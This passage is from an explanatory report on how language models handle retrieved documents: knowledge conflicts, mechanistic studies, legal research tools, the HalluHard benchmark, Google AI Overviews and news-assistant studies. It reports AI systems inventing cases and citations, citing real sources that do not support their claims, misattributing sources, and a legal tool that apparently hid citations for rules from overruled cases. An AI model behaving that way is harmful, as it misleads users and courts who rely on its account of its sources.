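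When the researchers multiplied the correct maximum dose of 30 mg by 1.5 in the document, GPT-4o adopted the false figure of 45 mg. When they multiplied it by 10, the model rejected the resulting 300 mg and returned to its earlier answer of 20 mg. It did the same when the document gave 3 mg or 12 mg. Rejecting the 300 mg dose prevented a dangerous answer, but 20 mg was still incorrect.

Across the benchmark, models adopted a value less often the further it was from their own answer. The olanzapine question doesn't quite fit that trend, because GPT-4o rejected 12 mg but accepted 45 mg, which is further from its own answer of 20 mg. Perhaps a maximum of 12 mg conflicts with what the model has learned about doses of 20 mg, while a maximum of 45 mg is compatible with it.

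Models were also less likely to adopt the document's value when they were more confident in their original answer, though even a confident model can give up a right answer. For the three models whose token probabilities were available, Wu and colleagues compared the average probability of the model's original answer with how often it adopted the document's value. The fitted lines had slopes between −0.1 and −0.45. At the steepest slope, a model that gave its original answer a probability of 90% would adopt the document's value 18 percentage points less often than one that gave it 50%. At the shallowest, the difference would be only 4 points.

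### What newer models do

Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the facts were obscure, and without the false sentence the models answered only about half of the questions correctly. But the rates were almost as high for the best-known facts, so lack of knowledge does not explain the high rates.

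Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer less often when they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. Their rates were 85.1% and 84.0%, and both fell to about 71% for the best-known third of the facts. Gemini's rate hardly changed, at 96.0%.

The instructions made a much larger difference. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 then adopted the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, but DeepSeek V3 still did so 70.8% of the time. When told to use only the document, all five models in the experiment adopted the false answer every time.

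This shows that the strongest models can follow an instruction about which source to use. Whether they can judge the source themselves remains untested, because all the documents in the experiment were false. With a true document, the same warning would presumably have made the models ignore a correction they needed.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that instructions worked less well on harder material. They used questions with more than one defensible answer, such as what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They first identified each model's preferred answer, then gave the model a passage that supported or contradicted it. When told to rely on its memory, GPT-5.2 gave its preferred answer 89.2% of the time if the passage supported that answer, 71.8% if the passage was implausible, and only 33.7% if the passage made a plausible case for another answer.

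GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than if the two agreed. Explaining why the passage differed from the model's belief made models follow the passage more, which helped when the task was to use the passage and hurt when it was to use memory.

Knowledge conflicts also affect models that grade other models' answers, a method used in many studies on hallucination. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil, so the correct answer according to the passage was that home treatment was possible. GPT-4o marked a response that gave this answer as wrong because the advice was dangerous. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than they agreed with each other.

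### Does reasoning help?

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier reasoning models on 1,000 questions drawn from recent Wikipedia articles. The documents needed to answer them were the pages those articles cited. When the search failed to find all the needed documents, GPT-5 answered wrongly 18.1% of the time, compared with 31.0% for GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering.

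When the search failed, all eight models still correctly answered most of the questions they could answer without documents. GPT-5 answered 87.9% of them correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 68.9%. The four reasoning models scored between 82% and 90%, and the four others between 68% and 78%. This is encouraging, but most documents from a failed search are merely unhelpful, and ignoring them is easier than rejecting a document that gives a plausible false answer.

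*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how misleading text affects two small models that can answer with or without reasoning. The researchers added short false explanations to 6,828 school science questions. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to between 77% and 80%. Without reasoning, it fell from 86.4% to between 74% and 76%. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies the harm. But Qwen was still more accurate with reasoning, and part of the larger drop may reflect its higher starting point. The other model, Hunyuan-7B, was slightly less accurate with reasoning than without it when given two false explanations.

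*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least likely to change a model's answer on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the model's resistance better than the fact's popularity did. Retrieval may therefore be least effective at correcting the kind of fact it is supposed to keep current.

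### Copying from the document and adding from memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of models to explain why they contradict or go beyond an accurate document. The study used responses from Llama 2 7B that people had checked for hallucinations. In its explanation, attention heads called copying heads carry information from the document to the point where the model is writing, and later feed-forward layers add knowledge stored in the weights. The model hallucinates when too little of the copied information survives or when the feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge.

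To measure the use of the document, the researchers took the 10% of document tokens that an attention head attended to most. They averaged the final vectors of those tokens and compared the result with the final vector at the current point in the response:

E = cosine similarity(average vector of attended document tokens, current vector)

To measure the use of stored knowledge, they converted the vector before and after a feed-forward layer into probabilities for the next token, and calculated how far the layer had changed them:

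P = JSD(probabilities before the layer ‖ probabilities after the layer)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the layer changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

E was higher on average for accurate responses than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads. P was higher for hallucinated responses in the later feed-forward layers. Further analysis suggested that the attention heads usually found the right part of the document, but the model lost the information while writing.

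To test whether these correlations were causal, Sun, Zang and colleagues added noise to the attention of copying heads and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward layers. Each change reduced the probability of accurate responses much more than the same change to other heads or layers.

They then tried to correct the balance as the model wrote. For each token, they calculated a hallucination score:

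H = α · (sum of P over the chosen feed-forward layers) − β · (sum of E over the copying heads)

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. If H exceeded a threshold, they multiplied the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and that of the feed-forward layers by a number below 1. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, this reduced hallucinations to some extent in three Llama models, without changing their weights.

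The division between the two parts is a simplification, because P measures any change that a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction, whether or not it involves a stored fact, and attention layers store facts too. A version of the score that works on whole passages was only slightly better than the best earlier method at detecting hallucinations in Llama 2 7B, scoring 0.746 against 0.729 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

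The more serious limitation for knowledge conflicts is that the researchers studied only accurate documents. The adjustment strengthens whatever the copying heads take from the document, so with the altered olanzapine document it would probably make 45 mg a more likely answer.

### When the text does not contain the answer

A search often returns text on the right subject that doesn't answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

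A text can count as sufficient even if the answer it gives is false, so the olanzapine document with the false 45 mg would qualify. Software can therefore classify a text without being given the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so with 93% accuracy on 115 examples that people had labelled. In one common benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the texts were insufficient.

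Models declined to answer less often once they had any retrieved text. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, because many of the texts contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any text makes a model more confident, though they did not test this. Retrieved text also supplies possible answers. If someone asks when a composer was born, a biography without that date may still contain the dates of a wedding, a premiere and a death. The model can then give one of those years as the birth year, and the answer will appear to come from the biography even though the biography does not support it.

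The problem continues in newer models. Do and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini more documents, and the models declined to answer less often, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

Refusing to answer whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would discard many good answers, since the strongest models in the study were still right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes the answer was already in the model's memory, and sometimes the text supplied one missing step or the model chose correctly between two options by chance. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence and withheld answers with a poor combined score. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the models still answered.

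### The cost of trusting either source

A developer can make a model rely more on documents or more on its memory, but either change reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To make a model rely more on its memory, Wu and colleagues compared its confidence in its answers with and without the document, on a common scale, and used the more confident answer. In 1,000 conflicts, half with a right document and half with a wrong one, GPT-4o would adopt about 107 wrong values from documents instead of 304, but it would keep 85 wrong memories instead of 21.

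That is a large improvement on the benchmark, where half of the conflicts involve a wrong document. In practice, the share may be much lower. Let w be the share of conflicts in which the document is wrong. Leaving out answers that match neither source, GPT-4o's error rates are approximately

without the correction: 0.608 · w + 0.041 · (1 − w)

with the correction: 0.214 · w + 0.170 · (1 − w)

The correction causes as many errors as it prevents when w, the share of conflicts in which the document is wrong, is about 0.25. Below that, it causes more errors than it prevents. A company whose chatbot answers from its own carefully checked manuals would probably be better off without the correction.

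Adding documents involves a similar trade-off. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the original one in a repeat of the test, the rate at which GPT-4o adopted wrong values fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. Claude Opus also adopted fewer wrong values, but its use of right values fell from 90.1% to 77.8%.

Other methods have not removed the problem. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes existing methods as biased towards either the document or memory. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that training on labelled conflicts is expensive and tied to particular subjects, and that comparing two answers when a question is asked is slow and can still favour fluent text.

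To reduce both errors, a model has to judge the source. A publication date would be enough to choose between the two pages about Kazakhstan's capital. In other cases, the model would have to consider who published a claim and whether independent sources support it. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this by placing one false article at the top of the search results in a simulated web. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it had unlimited searches and true articles were available. The questions were about invented people and companies, so GPT-5 could not answer from memory and had to compare the articles.

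## Retrieval on expert questions: legal research tools and HalluHard

A legal publisher should have less trouble with false articles than a system that searches the open web, because it chooses what goes into its collection. In 2023 and 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, connected language models to their databases. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in the spring of 2024 for their paper *Hallucination-Free?* (2025).

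### Three legal research tools

The team, most of them at Stanford, asked three legal research tools the same 202 questions, and also asked GPT-4, without search, for comparison. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search court decisions and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters owns along with Westlaw, searches only articles by the company's own lawyers.

The set contained 80 general questions, many from bar exams, and 70 whose answers depend on the court or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 were based on a mistake about the law. The researchers registered the list publicly in advance, so they could not pick questions on which the tools had already failed.

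The researchers graded every response by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support the statement it was cited for. They counted refusals and true answers without a citation as incomplete. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its responses, Westlaw in 33%, and Ask Practical Law AI in more than one in six. GPT-4's rate was 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but the rates remained far above zero.

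Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate is misleadingly low because the tool gave incomplete responses to 62% of the questions. It gave correct, supported responses to only 19%. Among complete responses, its hallucination rate was about half, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for error, and a single error was enough to fail a whole answer.

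One response from Lexis+ AI shows how a "hallucination-free" citation can still mislead. The tool stated that police may search the places in a car where a driver without identification might have hidden a wallet. It took this rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. Both cases exist, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* A lawyer who checked only that the cited case was real would have missed the error.

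Each tool listed the documents it retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answer and work out what had probably gone wrong. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. The columns add up to more than 100% because some hallucinations had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
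| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI more often failed at the search step. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. Westlaw more often found a useful document and misread it. Better search would not have prevented one such error, in which Westlaw's answer incorrectly described a court as recognising players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced.

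The publisher's control over its collection is of limited help, because a legal database includes decisions that later courts overruled. Their text is authentic but no longer states the law, and a search that matches wording can't distinguish them from decisions that still stand. Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added its citations after writing the answer and left out any case that carried a warning flag. If so, this safeguard against bad citations hid the sources of the statements that most needed checking.

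The rates are now dated. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with them because the tools appear to have been older versions, though UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quoted the 17% to 33% range in June 2026. The questions were also deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and they do not present their figures as the error rate for everyday legal work.

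### Short questions and long answers

Search has nearly solved hallucination on short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, *HALLUHARD*, 2026). An estimated 3% of the benchmark is faulty, so little room for improvement remains. Each SimpleQA question has one short answer that does not change, and the system only has to find a page that states it.

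Length alone doesn't make a question hard either. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects, the GPT-5 models hallucinate in only about 1% of claims, even without search. Fan and colleagues therefore designed HalluHard around detailed answers on specialised subjects, with sources. It has 950 opening questions:

- 250 legal questions, most of them from Magesh and colleagues' set.
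- 250 research questions drawn from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have more than 1,000 citations, and half have between 5 and 30.
- 250 medical questions drawn from treatment guidelines that were public before 2023.
- 200 programming tasks in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

After the model answers the opening question, a second model, playing the user, reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up. It does this twice, so each conversation has three answers. Except in programming, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source wherever the answer relies on one.

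Software then extracts claims from each answer, along with their citations, and samples five of them. For each claim it searches the web in up to five rounds and opens the pages and PDFs it finds. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and a judge model, GPT-5 mini, decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If the judge can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over. The result is

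hallucination rate = claims that fail either check / claims that the software could check

Programming responses rarely contain citations, so the judge reads the whole response instead. If it finds even one command that installs, imports or calls something that does not exist, it marks the response as a hallucination.

Two postgraduate students tested the judge by checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers, which took about ten hours. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these verdicts, respectively. SAFE, an older checking method that uses only the snippets in search results, matched the students on 81.8% of the support verdicts. The new judge still differs from the students on support for about one claim in eight, and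 if most of those differences went in the same direction, the published rates could be off by several points.

### How much search helped

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions each from law, research and medicine, plus all 200 programming tasks. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
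|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Opus improved most in research and medicine, where more than 80% of its claims had failed without search.

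The rate rose in two cells, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. Neither increase is large enough to show that search did harm. With about 1,500 claims in a legal cell and 600 responses in a programming cell, two equally good systems could differ by three to five points by chance. Most of the increase for Opus came from one language, Elixir, where about 13 more responses out of 150 failed. But search showed no sign of a benefit in those cells either. Perhaps GPT-5.2 had already learned the well-known cases in training, so that most of its remaining legal errors were like those Westlaw made even after retrieving the right document.

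A rate of 33.0% for Opus on legal questions looks the same as Westlaw's 33%, but Westlaw's figure is the share of *answers* with at least one error, while the figure for Opus is the share of *claims*. If each of five claims in an answer failed independently with a probability of 33%, the share of answers with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.67⁵ ≈ 0.86

Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the real share is probably lower than 86%, though almost certainly well above a third.

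Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both came out in late 2025, and newer models may well do better. Hallucination rates were falling even without search. GPT-5, released in August 2025, averaged 71.8% without reasoning, and GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% four months later.

### A real source that does not support the claim

Fan and colleagues distinguish two ways a cited claim can fail. In a reference failure, the source does not exist or the citation contains incorrect details. In a content-grounding failure, the source does not support the claim. Their example of the second is a sentence that correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but describes the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

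The table shows how often each happened on the research questions. A claim can fail both checks, so the first two columns add up to more than the third.

| Model | Reference failure | Content-grounding failure | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

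Search removed more than three quarters of the reference failures for both models. It did much less about content, especially for GPT-5.2. To see how well the models used the sources they cited correctly, take only the claims that passed the reference check:

unsupported share = (either − reference failure) / (100% − reference failure)

With search, 49% of GPT-5.2's claims with a real, correctly cited source went beyond that source or contradicted it, compared with 24% of Opus's. Without search, the shares were 66% for GPT-5.2 and 74% for Opus.

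Part of the explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links their searches returned. A model may therefore see only the title and abstract and fill in the rest, while the judge reads the full paper. A search tool that could open the files would probably remove some of these errors without any change to the model.

Claude Opus cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in content grounding. Encyclopedias state facts plainly on ordinary web pages, so those facts are easier to report correctly, though a researcher might still prefer the original paper. Opus's lower error rate therefore does not necessarily mean that it reads more carefully.

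Without search, content failures outnumbered reference failures by more than two to one. Fan and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training text. A paper's title appears in the reference lists of many other papers, while its detailed results may appear only in the paper itself. The pattern is similar in programming, where models invent functions more often than whole packages.

Content failures are also harder for a reader to detect. A reader can detect an invented paper by searching for its title, but to detect an unsupported claim, they have to open the source, find the passage and understand it. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

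### Repeated errors and extra reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as a conversation went on. The model's prompt includes its own earlier mistakes, and it sometimes cites the same wrong source again. Of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers to research questions, 34 reappeared later. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 19 of 152 did, and for Opus, 10 of 256. None of these runs used search.

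Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own errors. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, which repeated a fifth of its bad references, but ten repetitions are too few to change a model's rate much. The follow-up questions may also have required finer detail than the opening ones. The rate fell in programming, where conversations tended to narrow from a whole project to a single function.

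More reasoning did not consistently lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, rose to 33.5% at medium, and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus's rate fell only slightly, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high. Across all subjects, DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse than the version without reasoning, at 76.8% against 75.8%.

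Models that reason for longer also write longer answers and cite more sources. Opus cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort. If the error rate per claim stays the same, longer answers contain more false claims for the reader to find.

### Obscure paintings and imaginary ones

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions to test when models guess and when they decline to answer. Some questions were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of "Surface 6", a work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Others used the same wording about things that don't exist, such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by the imaginary Aisha K. Belmonte. The experiment included similar pairs of questions about research papers.

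The models declined more often when the item was invented, and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title doesn't appear in the training text, so the model can detect that it has no information about it. An obscure title may appear a few times, enough to make the question look answerable but not enough to answer it, and a model has an incentive to guess when a guess might be right.

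A chatbot that responds "I can't find this person" to a made-up name could therefore still invent an answer about a real customer with little information online. An employee who tests it with a made-up name may overestimate how reliably it declines to answer when it lacks information.

Search should help with obscure items, because a gallery's page can supply the dimensions of a painting. It can mislead a model about invented items, because a search engine usually returns results even when the item doesn't exist. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and the tool attributed to him a real case that a different judge had decided. Overall, though, the legal tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the user.

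### Does asking for citations inflate the rates?

HalluHard's rates are far higher than most people's experience of chatbots would suggest, and the citation rule is a likely reason. Without search, a model has to produce authors, titles, years and page numbers from memory, and models tend to get such rare facts wrong. A model that would otherwise have explained a legal rule correctly may attach the wrong case to it, which HalluHard counts as a hallucination even though the explanation is true.

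The grading is also strict. In the legal part, the prompt calls for exact page references, and under the judge's instructions any wrong detail in a citation counts as a reference failure. A claim also fails if the source supports most of it but not all. A lawyer might still find some of the failed answers useful, though sloppy.

So the 60.0% for Opus without search is the share of sampled, cited claims that failed the check against the cited source, not the share of all its statements that are false. Some design choices also lower the figure. If the judge can't open a source because of a technical problem, the claim does not count as a hallucination, and the software skips expressions of uncertainty.

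A claim is a hallucination under the paper's definition if neither the model's knowledge nor its documents support it. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so Fan and colleagues require citations, which give the judge something specific to check. They add on the *HalluHard* website that requiring sources keeps the test focused on unsupported claims rather than other qualities of an answer.

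The objection is strongest for the results without search. With search, reference failures fell to 6% or 7%, so faulty bibliographic details account for little of what remained. The rest are mostly claims that the cited source does not support, and a reader who relies on the citation can fairly object to those even if the claim is true. With search, 15.8% and 29.0% of responses to the programming tasks also contained failures, although these tasks are largely free of citations.

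The citation rule may still raise the hallucination rate by encouraging models to attach a source to everything, including statements they would otherwise have left general. Researchers could measure this effect by asking a model the same questions with and without the rule and checking each claim against any reliable source, not only the one it cites. Until then, HalluHard's figures are better evidence of how reliable a model's citations are than of how often the model is wrong.

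### Invented cases in court

In law, people rely on the citations. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for the decisions, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up.

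Charlotin, a law lecturer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor.

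Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 at the end of 2025, and by 17 May 2026 it was 1,455. The list tripled in less than ten months. It grew at a steady pace in 2026, by about five cases a day both before and after May.

These numbers can't show whether the models are getting better or worse, because more people may be using AI to write court papers, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. Some entries concern people who represented themselves, and in several early ones nobody identified the tool. The list can include cases involving either a chatbot without search or a professional research tool. UNC Law Library states that legal research tools with retrieval do hallucinate, citing a 2026 federal appeals case, *United States v. Farris*.

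Wider use of search should reduce the number of invented cases, since search is best at preventing reference failures. Software can catch many of the rest before filing, and Charlotin has built a reference checker, PelAIkan, to do this. Misrepresented cases are harder to catch, because a court finds one only if somebody reads the decision and compares it with the brief. The list also includes these, with seven in the *Mata* entry alone, but many probably go unnoticed.

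## Web search on everyday questions: chatbots and AI Overviews

Someone who asks about the news or a voting deadline depends on the live web, whereas a lawyer can look up a cited case in a database that holds the real decision. As in legal research, the search can find the wrong page, or the model can misreport the right one. The model may also answer without searching, and the page it finds may be false or out of date.

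### One claim in nine

More than 2 billion people see Google's AI Overviews. A custom Gemini model writes them from retrieved pages, and Google says this is why they generally don't hallucinate as other language models might. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this claim on a large scale in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, their software entered 55,393 trending US searches, each in a browser with no history. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited.

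| Result of the comparison | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page has 2023) |
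| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

Xu and colleagues count the claims in the last three rows, 11.0% of the total, as unsupported. They did not measure how many of these were false. The closest figure is the 2.7% that a cited page contradicts, but sometimes the page may be wrong and the overview right. Claims that no cited page mentions may also be true, and AXS may well sell Coachella tickets. But a claim in the first row is false if the cited page is wrong about it. The share of false claims could therefore be lower or higher than 11%, and estimating it would require checking a random sample against independent sources.

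In the Artemis error, the model misreported a page. The AXS claim could have come from the model's memory or from a page it read but did not cite. Both are content-grounding failures of the kind HalluHard found, though such failures are much rarer on these easier questions. Xu and colleagues also report that source quality had little to do with how well the sources supported the claims, so better pages alone would not remove the errors.

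The 11% figure is uncertain. Two graduate students checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each type, and agreed with 98. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of the three unsupported types and found the two mistaken verdicts too lenient. Grok accepted 89% of all claims, so the true rate could be several points higher if this leniency sometimes led it to accept an unsupported claim.

Other problems inflate the rate. The software did not read social media or video pages, which account for about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every claim counted as missing or contradicted in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather figures also change between the time Google writes an overview and the time the software reads the cited page. This largely explains why only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, compared with 94.8% in health.

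### News assistants in 2025

The largest earlier measurement, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covered news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

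The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, while 58% of the AI Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. The two studies used different standards. The EBU and BBC journalists counted only significant problems, but they also counted problems other than unsupported claims, such as opinion presented as fact.

Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study gives examples, such as falsely stating whether a source is available and crediting the wrong outlet for a syndicated story. In such cases the assistant may have found a good page and then misrepresented where its information came from. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25%. If all four gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%,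 so Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's study of February 2025. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the comparable part of the EBU study, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

### Before and after a fact check

A web search on an established news story usually finds many accurate pages, but a new false claim may have none until somebody debunks it. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before it published a fact check on them, and again afterwards. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after.

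| Subject | Errors before the fact check | After the fact check |
|---|---|---|
| Fake photo of a Ryanair cabin window | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All three corrected themselves |
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro called it real | Grok corrected itself, but both Gemini models repeated the error |
| Video of a march in September 2025 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models dated it to May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error |
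| New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani | Grok attributed a false quotation to him | Grok withdrew the quotation, but denied that he was mayor |

Before publication, there was often no page that would have corrected the model. The models should have answered that they could not verify the picture, but they often identified it confidently. For example, ChatGPT matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to an Israeli news report, with a date and a street in Tel Aviv.

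Once the article was published, its correction was available to every model, so any remaining error arose because the model did not search, did not find the article or did not use it. Full Fact does not report which of these happened. Grok's statement about Mamdani looks like outdated knowledge stored in its parameters, since he only took office in January 2026.

The test shows that a correction can reach an answer within days, but not how long this typically takes, because Full Fact does not state how long it waited before asking each question again. It also doesn't give the total number of claims it tested, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Some corrections take much longer. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches with stills from videos that the charity had debunked in the preceding months. For at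 least ten of the clips, the overviews still did not identify the claims as false.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, which is meant for developers, instead of the ordinary ChatGPT. It also thought it mattered that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures themselves. This is a serious point, because a model that can't open the link can't process the picture. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the check doesn't show what answers users would have got from the website beforehand.

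### Right one day and wrong the next

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and staff graded the answers by hand. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) reports that five models were tested.

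Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But the models sometimes gave an old figure or policy as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An outdated answer could come from the model's memory or from an old page. When a model applied a rule to the wrong nation, either the search found the wrong page or the model left out a limit the page stated.

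Asking questions daily can show when a correction appears, which the August test could not, and whether it lasts. An answer can improve overnight, as the report's title suggests, but it can also get worse, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Retrieval makes this kind of instability likely, because the system has to find a published correction again for every new answer. Xu and colleagues compared overviews that Google produced for the same search on different days. On average, about 16% of the pages cited in either overview appeared in both. The searches were on trending topics, so some of the change reflects real news, but the same question can lead to very different evidence.

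### Pages written to mislead

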